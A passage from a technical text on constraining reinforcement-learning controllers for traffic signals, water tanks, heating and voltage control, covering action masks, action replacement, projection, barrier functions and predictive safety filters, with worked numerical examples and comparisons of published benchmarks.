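In exact arithmetic, the probability of $a_2$ is still slightly above zero, but a computer's standard number format can't store a number that small, so it rounds to exactly zero. This works only if the replacement score is far below the other scores, because softmax leaves a noticeable probability at ordinary gaps. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (Peng, Chen and Zhang, 2025) avoids having to choose a replacement score by adding the logarithm of the mask to the scores. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a permitted action's score doesn't change, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a forbidden action's score becomes minus infinity.

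*No Prior Mask* (2023) describes the same operation as a division. The forbidden action had a probability of 0.25, so dividing each remaining action's probability by 1 − 0.25 raises it from 0.25 to 0.33.

### Why training still works

A policy-gradient method, such as the proximal policy optimization that Müller and Sabatelli used, changes each score in proportion to both how well the chosen action turned out and how strongly that score affects the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. With softmax, a small increase in the chosen action's score raises this logarithm by 1 minus that action's probability per unit of score, while a small increase in any other action's score lowers it by that other action's probability per unit.

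In the example of Huang and Ontañón, the task ends after one action and the reward is always 1. Suppose that the controller draws $a_0$. The resulting gradients are:

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With $a_2$ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked gradient is zero for $a_2$ because the program has replaced its score with a constant. The score the network computes for $a_2$ in this state does not affect the probabilities, so this decision provides no training signal for changing that score.

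Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the policy gradient of the masked policy, even though the mask restricts the choice of action from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies this kind of training, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is softmax, so the masked probabilities are differentiable too and the theorem applies.

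The result applies to the network and the mask together, and doesn't imply that the network would behave well without the mask. It also holds only if the program uses the masked probabilities both to draw actions and to compute the update. If the program drew actions with the mask but computed the update without it, the update would follow the first row of the table and lower the score of $a_2$, even though $a_2$ was never an option.

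This mistake can also occur in proximal policy optimization, which compares each action's probability before and after an update. In the example, masking raises a permitted action's probability from 25% to 33%, although Müller and Sabatelli write that the probability is the same with and without the mask. Suppose that training in other states raises the network's score for $a_2$ from 1 to 2. The unmasked probability of $a_0$ falls from 25% to 17%, while its masked probability stays at 33%. A program that compared unmasked probabilities would register a change in behaviour that had not occurred. The method works as intended if both probabilities come from masked scores.

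Müller and Sabatelli also compute the entropy bonus over only the permitted actions, so with a mask the bonus never causes, at any temperature, the early changes it caused under a penalty. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, describes a hard mask as the limit of an ever larger penalty. But a mask takes full effect from the first step of training, when the policy is still far from optimal.

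### Masks in Q-learning

Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The controller normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes takes a random one to explore. The mask limits both choices. *No Prior Mask* takes the maximum over permitted actions only, and *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws exploratory actions only from the permitted set.

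The mask must also enter the target towards which training moves each estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $A(s')$ is the set of actions permitted there. At the two-phase junction, suppose that phase A has just turned green, twelve cars are waiting, and the discount factor is 0.98. Only "keep" is permitted, both now and in the next state, when the green has lasted 5 seconds. The network estimates −200 for "keep" in that next state and −150 for "change". The correct target is −12 − 0.98 × 200 = −208. A maximum over both actions would give −159, using an estimate for "change" that experience can't correct because the controller never changes phase at 5 seconds. The network would then overrate starting a new green.

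### The two-phase junction, decision by decision

Let $g$ be the seconds of green so far. The mask for the running example needs two tests. "Change" is permitted if $g \ge 10$, and "keep" is permitted if $g + 5 \le 60$, since a green that continues now will last at least until the next decision. Here is one possible cycle:

| Time (s) | Signal | Green so far (s) | Permitted set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
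| 0, 5 | A green | 0, 5 | keep | keep |
| 10 | A green | 10 | keep, change | keep |
| 15 | A green | 15 | keep, change | change |
| 15–20 | clearance | – | no decision | – |
| 20, 25 | B green | 0, 5 | keep | keep |
| 30–75 | B green | 10–55 | keep, change | keep each time |
| 80 | B green | 60 | change | change |
| 80–85 | clearance | – | no decision | – |

If the network's scores at 5 seconds are 1 for "keep" and 2 for "change", softmax alone would end the green early with a probability of 73%. The mask makes that probability zero. At 10 seconds the mask allows both actions, so the same scores give a 73% probability of changing. Each of the two phases has 13 possible values of elapsed green, from 0 to 60 seconds, so the mask covers 26 cases. The controller can choose either action in 20 of them.

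The interval between decisions affects how the limits apply. If the controller makes a decision every 5 seconds, a minimum green of 12 seconds would delay the first permitted change until 15 seconds. With a maximum green of 62 seconds, the mask would force a change at 60 seconds, because the next opportunity, at 65 seconds, would exceed the limit.

The green time that a minimum-green mask guarantees also depends on when the count starts. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (Usaid, Silaych and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mask that excludes yellow time from elapsed green. At the two-phase junction, a clock that started with the "change" command would count the 5-second clearance as green, so a 10-second minimum would guarantee drivers only 5 seconds of green. Usaid and colleagues also block further changes during yellow, so the signal always completes a change it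 has begun. They have tested their system's vehicle counting, but not yet its controller.

### A graph of phases with a timing function

With eight phases, some of which can't follow each other directly, a designer needs a more general description. Müller and Sabatelli draw a graph in which each phase is a node and each possible change from one phase to another is an arrow, or edge. Their function from the first section, $f(e, H, D)$, returns 1 if edge $e$ is open now and 0 if it is closed, given the past phases $H$ and their durations $D$.

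Each phase also has an edge to itself, which represents staying in that phase. When a phase reaches its maximum time, $f$ returns 0 for that edge and the signal must change phase. For a minimum green, $f$ returns 0 for the edges to other phases until the minimum time has passed. At Lemgo, phase 2 gives green to east–west traffic and the pedestrians walking alongside it, while phase 3 gives green to the same vehicles but not the pedestrians. The 10-second pedestrian minimum therefore applies to the edge from phase 2 to phase 3.

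The mask has one entry per phase:

$$m_i(t) = \bigvee_{x} f\big((p_x, p_i), H(t), D(t)\big)$$

The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", so phase $p_i$ is available if at least one edge into it is open. Since the signal can only leave the phase it is in, $f$ must return 0 for every edge that starts elsewhere.

Suppose phase 3 has just ended and the signal is in phase 1, which is all red. The edge back to phase 3 is open, but the edges to phases 6 and 7, which serve north–south traffic, stay closed until the all-red has lasted more than 6 seconds. Ignoring the other phases, the safety mask therefore permits phases 1 and 3 at first, and then 1, 3, 6 and 7. Going back to phase 3 would produce the stressful green–red–green sequence from the first section.

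Müller and Sabatelli forbid phase 3 with a second mask for comfort rules. An action is available only if both masks permit it, so the signal stays in phase 1 for the first 6 seconds and can then remain there or move to phase 6 or 7. Combining masks can only shorten the list of available actions, and in a badly designed system it could leave none.

### Rings and barriers

North American signal controllers usually arrange the same knowledge in a ring-and-barrier structure. American engineers call each of eight numbered traffic movements a "phase". Here, "movement" means one of these eight, and "phase" still means a combination of movements that have green at the same time. In the usual numbering, through movements have even numbers and left turns have odd numbers.

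Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the structure to a simulation of seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta. Ring 1 contains movements 1 to 4, and ring 2 contains movements 5 to 8. One movement from each ring has green at any time. A barrier separates movements 1, 2, 5 and 6, which belong to one road, from movements 3, 4, 7 and 8, which belong to the other. Of the 16 ways to pick one movement from each ring, this leaves eight compatible pairs:

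- 1+5, 1+6, 2+5 and 2+6 on one side of the barrier
- 3+7, 3+8, 4+7 and 4+8 on the other

The eight pairs form the action space, so the controller can't combine movements from both roads. The mask has to enforce the timing. Within one side of the barrier, each ring can change without the other, but both must change together to cross it. To see what this implies, suppose that each ring serves its movements in numerical order, that it may skip a left turn, and that the signal can leave the first road only from 2+6:

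| Green now | Minimum greens | Permitted next |
|---|---|---|
| 1+5 | 1 complete, 5 not | 1+5, 2+5 |
| 2+5 | 5 complete, 2 not | 2+5, 2+6 |
| 2+6 | 2 complete, 6 not | 2+6 |
| 2+6 | both complete | 2+6, 3+7, 3+8, 4+7, 4+8 |

In the third row, movement 2 could end its green, but the only available next movement is across the barrier, so movement 2 has to wait for movement 6. The program in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) follows the same order, first deriving the feasible pairs from the signal's current state and then giving all other pairs large negative scores.

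Some designs add yellow and red clearance to the list of actions. Kwesiga and colleagues instead record, for each ring, the active movement and the one the controller has chosen next. The two differ only during clearance, and the mask permits no new choice until clearance ends. The mask takes its minimum green and clearance times from the real junctions' timing plans, which traffic engineers already maintain.

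Kwesiga and colleagues also avoid requesting decisions when the controller has no choice to make. A ring needs no new decision during clearance or the minimum green that follows. Once the minimum green ends, it needs one every second. However, all seven junctions decide together as soon as any one of them needs a decision. The others may still be in a minimum green, in which case the mask limits them to their current phase.

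### When elapsed time is missing from the state

The mask can use information that the network doesn't receive. At the two-phase junction, the mask could use the signal's clock while the network receives only the phase and the queues. The controller would still obey both green-time limits. But with ten cars waiting on each road, the network would compute the same scores at 10 seconds of green as at 55, when the green can last only one more step. The scores couldn't account for the upcoming forced change, and training would average over situations with different consequences.

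*VAM* adds the mask to the state. At the junction this would help only partly, because the mask is the same from 10 to 55 seconds. Adding elapsed green solves the problem, and Kwesiga and colleagues include it for every movement. Müller and Sabatelli include the current phase and its elapsed time, but not the previous phase, which their comfort rule depends on. During all red, their network must infer from the queues which road has just had green, while the mask uses a separate record of it.

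The mask can't enforce the rule if the mask itself lacks the elapsed time. Suppose the mask program keeps its own count of seconds and restarts 40 seconds into a green. Its count returns to zero, which is harmless for the minimum green but could let the green last 100 seconds. Usaid and colleagues plan to take the phase and timing from the signal controller, although their traffic data come from cameras.

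### Training with a mask and running without one

Masked training gives the network no direct experience of forbidden actions. Its score for "change" at 5 seconds of green comes from what it learned at 10 seconds and later, when changing is often right if one road is empty and the other is full. If someone removes the mask after training, the network will probably recommend changing at 5 seconds in the same situation. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from controllers trained to play a strategy game, the controllers still played to some extent but issued many invalid commands.

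Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, looked inside networks trained on computer games to explain this. With masked training, the network's internal representations of states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 with those of states where it was invalid, since nothing in training required the network to tell them apart. The researchers added an output that predicts which actions are valid and trained it alongside the masked policy, giving more weight to mistakes that would change the policy more. The correlation fell to about 0.4. When the predictions replaced the true mask after training, the average score was 43.2, compared with 43.9 for the true mask.

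A 2% loss is small in a game where nobody can supply the true mask. For a minimum green, however, a clock can determine exactly when the signal may change, so relying on a prediction that is only usually right would be a poor choice. Engineers who install a masked controller should therefore treat the mask as part of the controller. They can still tighten the mask after training. Raising the minimum green from 10 to 15 seconds takes effect at the next decision, although the network may need more training to perform well under the new limit.

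### Preferences written as safety rules

A mask can enforce any rule that a designer can write as a list of permitted actions, including rules unrelated to safety. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses masks as a general way to put human knowledge into a controller. The comfort rule at Lemgo is an example, and it slightly reduced the controller's performance.

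Peng and colleagues use a mask to coordinate the junctions along a main road. In one mode, the mask limits each junction to certain phases during set periods, so that drivers meet one green light after another. A second mode, meant for heavy traffic, allows only phases that serve the main inbound direction during set periods. A third mode allows all eight phases, so another part of the system must enforce any minimum green time.

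These restrictions are plans for moving traffic, but the mask encodes them in the same way as a ban on conflicting greens. A side street with forty cars waiting can't get a green during a coordination period, however large the benefit. The plan can also conflict with a safety rule. If it permits only two phases, and both are unavailable because a clearance interval has not finished, the junction should delay the plan and complete the clearance. A program can do this if it keeps the coordination mask separate from the safety mask and drops the coordination mask whenever no phase satisfies both. A single merged list of zeros and ones doesn't record which zeros the program may ignore.

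## Correcting forbidden actions after the controller chooses

An action mask requires knowing which commands are permitted before the controller chooses. A program can check each phase of a traffic signal with eight phases, but it can't check every power setting of a heat pump that can run anywhere between 0 and 10 kilowatts. Action replacement and action projection require less information in advance because a safety layer checks only the command the controller proposes, and changes it only if it fails the check.

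### Replacement

Let $a$ be the proposed action and $m(s,a)$ the result of the check, 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden, as with the mask. Krasowski and colleagues write the executed action as

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } m(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{if } m(s,a) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where the replacement function $\psi$ returns a permitted action for each state. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most designs either draw actions at random until one passes the check or use a fallback controller, a simple rule that always gives a permitted command.

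At the two-phase junction, a random replacement and a fallback give the same result. If the controller proposes "change" at 5 seconds of green, the only permitted replacement is "keep". At the Lemgo junction, a random replacement could start any permitted phase, while a fallback could stay in the current one. But "stay" is forbidden once a green reaches its maximum, so the fallback also needs an instruction for that case.

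A fallback needs only one permitted action per state, so the computing time doesn't grow with the number of actions. Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when there is too little time to identify all the permitted actions.

Some designs stay closer to the controller's proposal. Krasowski and colleagues describe one by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the controller ranks several actions and the safety layer executes the highest-ranked permitted one. In another, by Shao and colleagues, the layer tests random commands near the proposal and executes the nearest one that passes, or a fallback if none does.

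### Projection

Projection chooses the permitted action closest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \operatorname{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to } m(s, \hat a) = 1$$

When a command is a single number, projection replaces any value beyond the limit with the limit. If the controller proposes 9 kilowatts of heating and at most 7 are permitted, projection changes the command to 7, the nearest permitted value.

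With two commands, finding the nearest permitted action becomes an optimisation problem. Suppose a heat pump and a battery share a connection that can carry 7 kilowatts, and the controller proposes 6 for the heat pump and 3 for charging the battery. The total is 2 kilowatts too high. The nearest permitted pair is 5 and 2, at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$. Taking the whole cut from the battery would give 6 and 1, at a distance of 2.

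The designer decides what "nearest" means. If a squared change to the heat pump counts three times as much as one to the battery, the projection gives the heat pump 5.5 and the battery 1.5 instead. This keeps the rooms warmer and charges the battery more slowly, but both corrections satisfy the limit.

The nearest permitted action may not be unique. If a heat pump must either stay off or run at 3 to 7 kilowatts and the controller chooses 1.5, then 0 and 3 are equally close. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) avoids such ties by assuming that the permitted set is convex, which means that every point between two permitted commands is also permitted.

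Projection suits numerical commands because numbers have natural distances between them, but phases usually don't. If phase 3 is forbidden, the numbering doesn't show whether phase 1 or phase 6 is the better substitute.

A mask can also handle numerical actions by scaling the full range down to the permitted one. The version that Krasowski and colleagues tested requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if the full range is 0 to 10 kilowatts and the limit is 7, the controller can only use 3 to 7. A proposal of 9 becomes 6.6, but a proposal of 3, which was already within the limit, becomes 4.2, and the heating can never switch off.

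### Control barrier functions

A minimum tank level restricts the state, while a safety layer can only change the command. A control barrier function converts the first kind of limit into the second. It assigns each state a number $h(s)$ that is positive when the system is inside the limit and zero at the limit. In a simple form, the layer permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

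where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose a tank like the one at the waterworks holds 1,600 cubic metres per metre of depth and has variable-speed pumps that can deliver up to 500 cubic metres an hour. The level is 3.2 metres, the minimum is 3, and demand is 400 cubic metres an hour. Let $h$ be the level minus 3 metres, and let $\alpha$ be 0.2 per hour. The level may then fall by at most $\alpha h$ = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 metres an hour. This is 64 cubic metres an hour, so the pumps must deliver at least 336. If the controller's command is 300, to save electricity, projection raises it to 336. At a level of 3.05 metres the pumps would have to deliver at least 384, and at 3 metres the full 400.

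The calculation is fast when the command enters the equation for $dh/dt$ linearly, as pumping does here. With the usual straight-line distance, the projection is then a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. If demand may be up to 30 cubic metres an hour higher than measured, the layer adds 30 to the required flow.

Finding a suitable $h$ is harder. Suppose demand is about to rise to 700 for two hours. After an hour at 336, the tank is 256 cubic metres above its minimum. Even at full power, the pumps fall 200 cubic metres short in each of the next two hours, and the level drops below 3 metres. The barrier condition then requires more water than the pumps can deliver. A better function would require a reserve for the peak, but Krasowski and colleagues note that such functions are not easy to find.

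### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans ahead explicitly. At each decision it looks for a sequence of commands $a_0, \dots, a_{L-1}$ whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal $a$:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \operatorname{dist}(a, a_0) \quad \text{subject to } s_{l+1} = g(s_l, a_l),\ \ s_l \in S_{\text{ok}},\ \ s_L \in M$$

Here $g$ is a model that predicts the next state, $S_{\text{ok}}$ contains the states that satisfy the rules, and $M$ is a set of final states within which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The filter executes $a_0$ and plans again at the next decision.

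In the tank example, suppose the forecast demand for the next four hours is 400, 700, 700 and 400 cubic metres, and that demand stays below 500 afterwards. Any level of at least 3 metres is then an acceptable final state. The tank starts 320 cubic metres above its minimum. Demand removes 400 in the first hour, and the tank loses a net 200 in each of the next two hours even at full power. It must therefore receive 400 + 200 + 200 − 320 = 480 cubic metres in the first hour. The filter raises the proposed 300 to 480, whereas the barrier function raised it only to 336.

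If the software finds no solution at a later decision, the filter continues with the previous plan, which in this case means running the pumps at full power. That plan may fail if demand exceeds the forecast. Allowing for demand 10% above the forecast would require 660 cubic metres in the first hour, which is more than the pumps can deliver, so a filter with this margin would have had to start filling the tank earlier.

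Krasowski and colleagues encountered two practical problems with projection. Small numerical errors could leave the optimisation without a solution, so they had to reuse earlier results or switch to a fallback. Projection also tends to put the system close to its limit, where fewer actions are permitted at the next decision, and after several forbidden proposals in a row, hardly any permitted actions may be left. They suggest moving the corrected action some distance inside the boundary instead.

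### Voltage control

Voltage limits are rules about the grid's state, and violations must be corrected quickly. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports that most learned voltage controllers still rely on fixed penalties. It adds that avoiding violations in the final policy is not enough if training causes them.

*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) adds a safety layer to MADDPG, a method that trains several controllers together. The layer corrects any command that would lead to an unsafe voltage. The paper compares this design to two alternatives, MADDPG without the layer and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization. Both alternatives subtract a penalty for voltage violations from the reward, and all three use the same network architecture.

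The design with the layer avoided the voltage penalties, learned more efficiently and came closer to the best policy. MAPPO never fully eliminated small spikes in violations and ended with a slightly higher long-term cost than MADDPG with a penalty. The comparison supports correcting commands, but a hard guarantee would also require a proven bound on the error in the layer's voltage predictions.

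*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a projection layer that reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The largest remaining violation was 0.0104 of the nominal voltage, or about 2.4 volts on a 230-volt supply. The review describes this as within the ±5% operating band but not negligible, and concludes that such a layer cannot guarantee compliance without a fallback.

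### What the equipment receives

The three kinds of restriction also change how often the controller tries each permitted action. Suppose that a controller gives four phases probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, that phase 1 is currently forbidden, and that the fallback is phase 4:

| Phase | Policy | Mask | Random replacement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forbidden) | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
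| 2 | 30% | 50% | 43% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% | 23% | 50% |

The mask keeps phase 2 three times as likely as phase 4, as in the original policy. Random replacement spreads the forbidden 40% evenly across the permitted phases, which makes their probabilities more similar. A fallback gives the whole 40% to phase 4, so the phase that was least likely under the original policy becomes the most likely.

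With numerical commands, projection concentrates probability on the boundary. If the controller draws heating commands from a bell curve with a mean of 6 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of the proposals exceed the limit of 7. Projection changes all of them to exactly 7, so the controller tries that command far more often than any other.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that random replacement encourages exploration but makes less use of what the controller has already learned. They also warn that replacement and projection may cause problems for on-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization, which assume that the training data come from the current policy.

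### Which action to learn from

After a correction, there are two actions to choose from as training data. Suppose that the controller proposes 9 kilowatts, the layer executes 7, the reward is −3, and the designer subtracts 2 for the correction. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| Learning data | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 9 kW | −3 |
| Proposal with penalty | 9 kW | −5 |
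| Executed action | 7 kW | −3 |
| Both | 9 kW and 7 kW, separately | −5 and −3 |

In every case, the recorded next state is the one that followed from the 7 kilowatts.

Training on the action the controller proposed, rather than the corrected one, treats the safety layer as part of the environment, so the training algorithm needs no modification. If the layer reduces a 9-kilowatt command to 7 kilowatts, the controller learns that commanding 9 produces the effects of 7. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) formalises this view for a perfect filter, one that changes an action only when that action would take the system out of the safe set.

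The drawback is that proposals of 8, 9 and 10 kilowatts all produce the same result, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the best command is 5 kilowatts, a controller that proposes 9 gets no signal that 8 is closer. The same happens with two commands on the shared connection, where proposals of (6, 3) and (7, 4) both become (5, 2).

Penalizing the controller for each correction restores the missing signal. If the penalty is 0.5 times the squared distance between the proposal and the correction, proposals of 8, 9 and 10 kilowatts that are corrected to 7 reduce the reward by 0.5, 2 and 4.5. The controller can then improve by moving its proposals towards the permitted range, and will need the safety layer less often.

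Another approach treats the projection as the last step of the policy and computes how a change in the proposal affects the executed command. But if the limit is 7, lowering the proposal from 9 to 8.9 still gives 7, so the computed effect is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same best achievable performance, but training can go differently. With TD3, whose network outputs a single command instead of a distribution, several runs failed to converge when projection was treated as part of the policy. Treating it as part of the environment worked better, partly because an imperfect value estimate is never completely flat. Extra loss terms fixed the policy approach, but it took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

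When a controller learns from the executed action, each record correctly pairs an action with its effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this approach for the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions. But Krasowski and colleagues found that training on executed actions helped with projection and hurt with replacement, and the harm was especially clear with proximal policy optimization. They recommend it only for off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

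The two recommendations are largely compatible. An estimate of the effect of using 7 kilowatts is valid whether the controller or the correction chose that value. But an on-policy update adjusts the policy as if it had sampled the recorded action, and a random replacement may be an action the policy would almost never choose. Masking a list of actions avoids this problem because the chosen and executed actions are the same.

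### A benchmark from 2023

In the 2023 version of their study, Krasowski and colleagues compared all three restrictions on two simulated control tasks. In one, a motor had to hold a pendulum upright. In the other, a four-rotor drone (quadrotor) had to hover at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. Its state had six variables, and the controller set two commands.

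They tested TD3, soft actor-critic, deep Q-learning, and two configurations of proximal policy optimization, one with numerical commands and one with a list of actions. Each of the five configurations ran with ten random seeds, so an average over all of them covers 50 training runs. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. All the restrictions used the same safe set, computed in advance, so differences between them did not come from stricter or looser rules.

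Every restricted controller stayed safe throughout. The unrestricted ones committed violations in training and continued to do so after their performance had levelled off.

On the drone, random replacement earned the highest average reward of the three restrictions when the controllers learned from the actions they proposed. It also needed far fewer corrections than projection. For masks, Krasowski and colleagues measured the size of the permitted set instead of counting corrections, which makes the comparison less direct. Their mask for numerical commands worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone.

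For both replacement and projection, adding a penalty for each correction produced the highest rewards and the fewest corrections. The average reward exceeded that of the unrestricted controllers, and a constant penalty was enough. A fallback with this penalty was also among the best-performing designs and was simple to implement. Because projection led to extra corrections and numerical difficulties, Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless the designer already has a barrier function or predictive filter.

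They consider the results likely to transfer to real systems, since engineers often describe complicated equipment with a simple model and a bounded disturbance. That argument is stronger for safety than for the ranking of restrictions by reward. If the model covers everything the equipment can do, a safety layer works the same way on a pump as on a pendulum, but which restriction earns the most reward depends on the task.

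Markgraf and colleagues point out that in tasks like the two benchmarks, the safe set is centred on the position that the controller has to reach, so the safest place is also the target. In infrastructure, better performance often means operating closer to a limit. Letting a tank run low until electricity is cheap may save money, and ending a green light early may reduce delay. The best permitted command then often lies on the boundary of what is allowed. Projection puts the corrected command on that boundary, while a random replacement may land far from it. Neither benchmark includes a minimum duration or a daily count, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks and with more varied rules.

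### Later results on the ranking

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, tested better masks for numerical commands and got a different ranking. In a navigation task where the permitted actions made up 70% of the full range on average, replacement beat the unrestricted controller but did significantly worse than masking. It also did worse than two of the masks in a task with a power limit. On the two-dimensional quadrotor, replacement and two of the masks tied for the best result.

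Stolz and colleagues conclude that masking seems to perform better when the permitted actions are not too small a share of all actions. Masks may therefore have performed poorly in the 2023 benchmark because the mask tested there could represent only a centred box of commands. The 2025 paper on safety shields for Dyna-Q repeats that replacement performed best, but it cites the 2023 benchmark for this and so adds no independent support. Several of the same researchers worked on both benchmarks, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

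### Adding a penalty to a restriction

A designer can combine a safety layer, which prevents violations, with a penalty that trains the controller to propose fewer forbidden commands. A penalty weight that is too small would lead to violations if the penalty were used alone, but with a working safety layer it leads only to more corrections.

The weight can still affect performance. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with a simulated building in which the controller sets the power of a battery and a heat pump. The indoor temperature must stay between 18 and 24 degrees, and the reward falls with electricity costs and with the squared distance from a target temperature. Projection enforced the limits. They trained the controller with TD3 and with A2C, which draws its commands from a distribution, and penalised the squared size of each correction:

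| Penalty weight | TD3: corrections | TD3: total reward | A2C: corrections | A2C: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −16.1 | 17.5 | −14.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | −18.7 | 12.6 | −14.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −20.0 | 7.3 | −13.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −23.1 | 4.7 | −13.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | −20.9 | 2.2 | −13.4 |

The figures are averages per test run, and the reward totals exclude the penalty. With TD3, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated corrections but made the total reward about 7 points worse. With A2C, corrections also fell sharply, and the reward improved slightly. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 8 to 12, so the evidence for A2C's small reward gain is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that corrections fell.

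Results were less favourable in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the best route ran close to the forbidden region. With A2C, a penalty weight of 2 lowered the total reward from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100. Even a weight of 0.1 made both slightly worse. A pump controller that saves money by running the tank close to its minimum may resemble this task more than the pendulum, so its designer should compare versions trained with and without the penalty.

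## The conditions on which a guarantee rests

Masks, replacement and projection all depend on a check that separates permitted commands from forbidden ones. If the check covers too short a period, or is based on a false assumption about the equipment, the system can break a rule even though the restriction blocks every command that fails the check.

### When one step ahead is too little

Suppose a tank must hold at least 2.0 metres of water. The level falls by 2 centimetres a minute while the pump is off and holds steady or rises while it is on. The pump must stay off for at least 30 minutes after each stop to protect the motor. The controller makes a decision every 5 minutes.

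At a level of 2.3 metres, the controller proposes switching the pump off. A check predicts a level of 2.2 metres in five minutes and permits the command. The rest period then makes "stay off" the only permitted command for 30 minutes. The level reaches the 2.0-metre limit after 15 minutes and falls to 1.7 metres before the pump may start again. The mistake was the first command, which the controller gave while the level was still above the limit.

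A correct mask has to account for the whole rest period. The level falls by 60 centimetres in 30 minutes, so the mask must forbid switching off below 2.6 metres. If demand can lower the level by 3 centimetres a minute, the threshold rises to 2.9 metres.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give a similar example with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, consumers draw up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their program calculated that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From that level, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and bring the tank to 99.

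Looking one step ahead is enough at the two-phase junction because each of the 26 combinations of phase and elapsed green has at least one permitted command, and every permitted command leads to another of the 26. The tank requires looking further ahead because switching the pump off makes the only remedy unavailable for the next half hour.

### Finding the safe set

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system can be within its limits yet in a state from which every available command eventually leads to a violation. The tank at 2.3 metres is in such a state once its pump has stopped. The safe set excludes these states.

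A program can find the safe set by elimination. It starts with all states that satisfy the rules and removes each one in which no permitted command is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing.

For the tank, the first pass removes every state below 2.1 metres in which the pump must rest for at least five more minutes, because the level would drop below 2.0 in that time. The second pass removes states below 2.2 metres with at least ten minutes of rest left, since they lead to states that the first pass removed. After six passes, one for each five minutes of the rest period, no more states drop out:

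| Time since the pump stopped | Lowest safe level if the tank falls 2 cm a minute | Lowest safe level if it falls 3 cm a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2.60 m | 2.90 m |
| 5 minutes | 2.50 m | 2.75 m |
| 10 minutes | 2.40 m | 2.60 m |
| 20 minutes | 2.20 m | 2.30 m |
| 30 minutes | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |

The first row gives the mask's threshold for switching off. At 2 centimetres a minute, a level of 2.3 metres is safe 20 minutes into the rest period but not after only 10. The check must therefore use both the water level and how long the pump has rested.

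Alshiekh and colleagues treat the same calculation as a game. The environment picks the flows, the controller picks the valve setting, and the safe set contains the states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. For the hot-water tank, the game has 602 states. They prove that the resulting restriction always leaves the controller at least one action. They also prove that it forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with what the designer knows, that action could lead to a violation that no later action can rule out.

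Elimination becomes impractical when the state has many continuous variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the limit at about six for the standard method. Predictive safety filters avoid computing the whole safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that these filters only need to find one backup path from the current state into a smaller set already known to be safe.

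### The proof by induction

Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions that the check permits in state $s$. In the scheme that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the check may permit an action only if every state $s'$ that the action could lead to satisfies

$$s' \in S_{\text{ok}} \quad \text{and} \quad A(s') \neq \varnothing$$

The next state must comply with the rules and have at least one permitted action. The five-minute check on the tank tested only the first condition.

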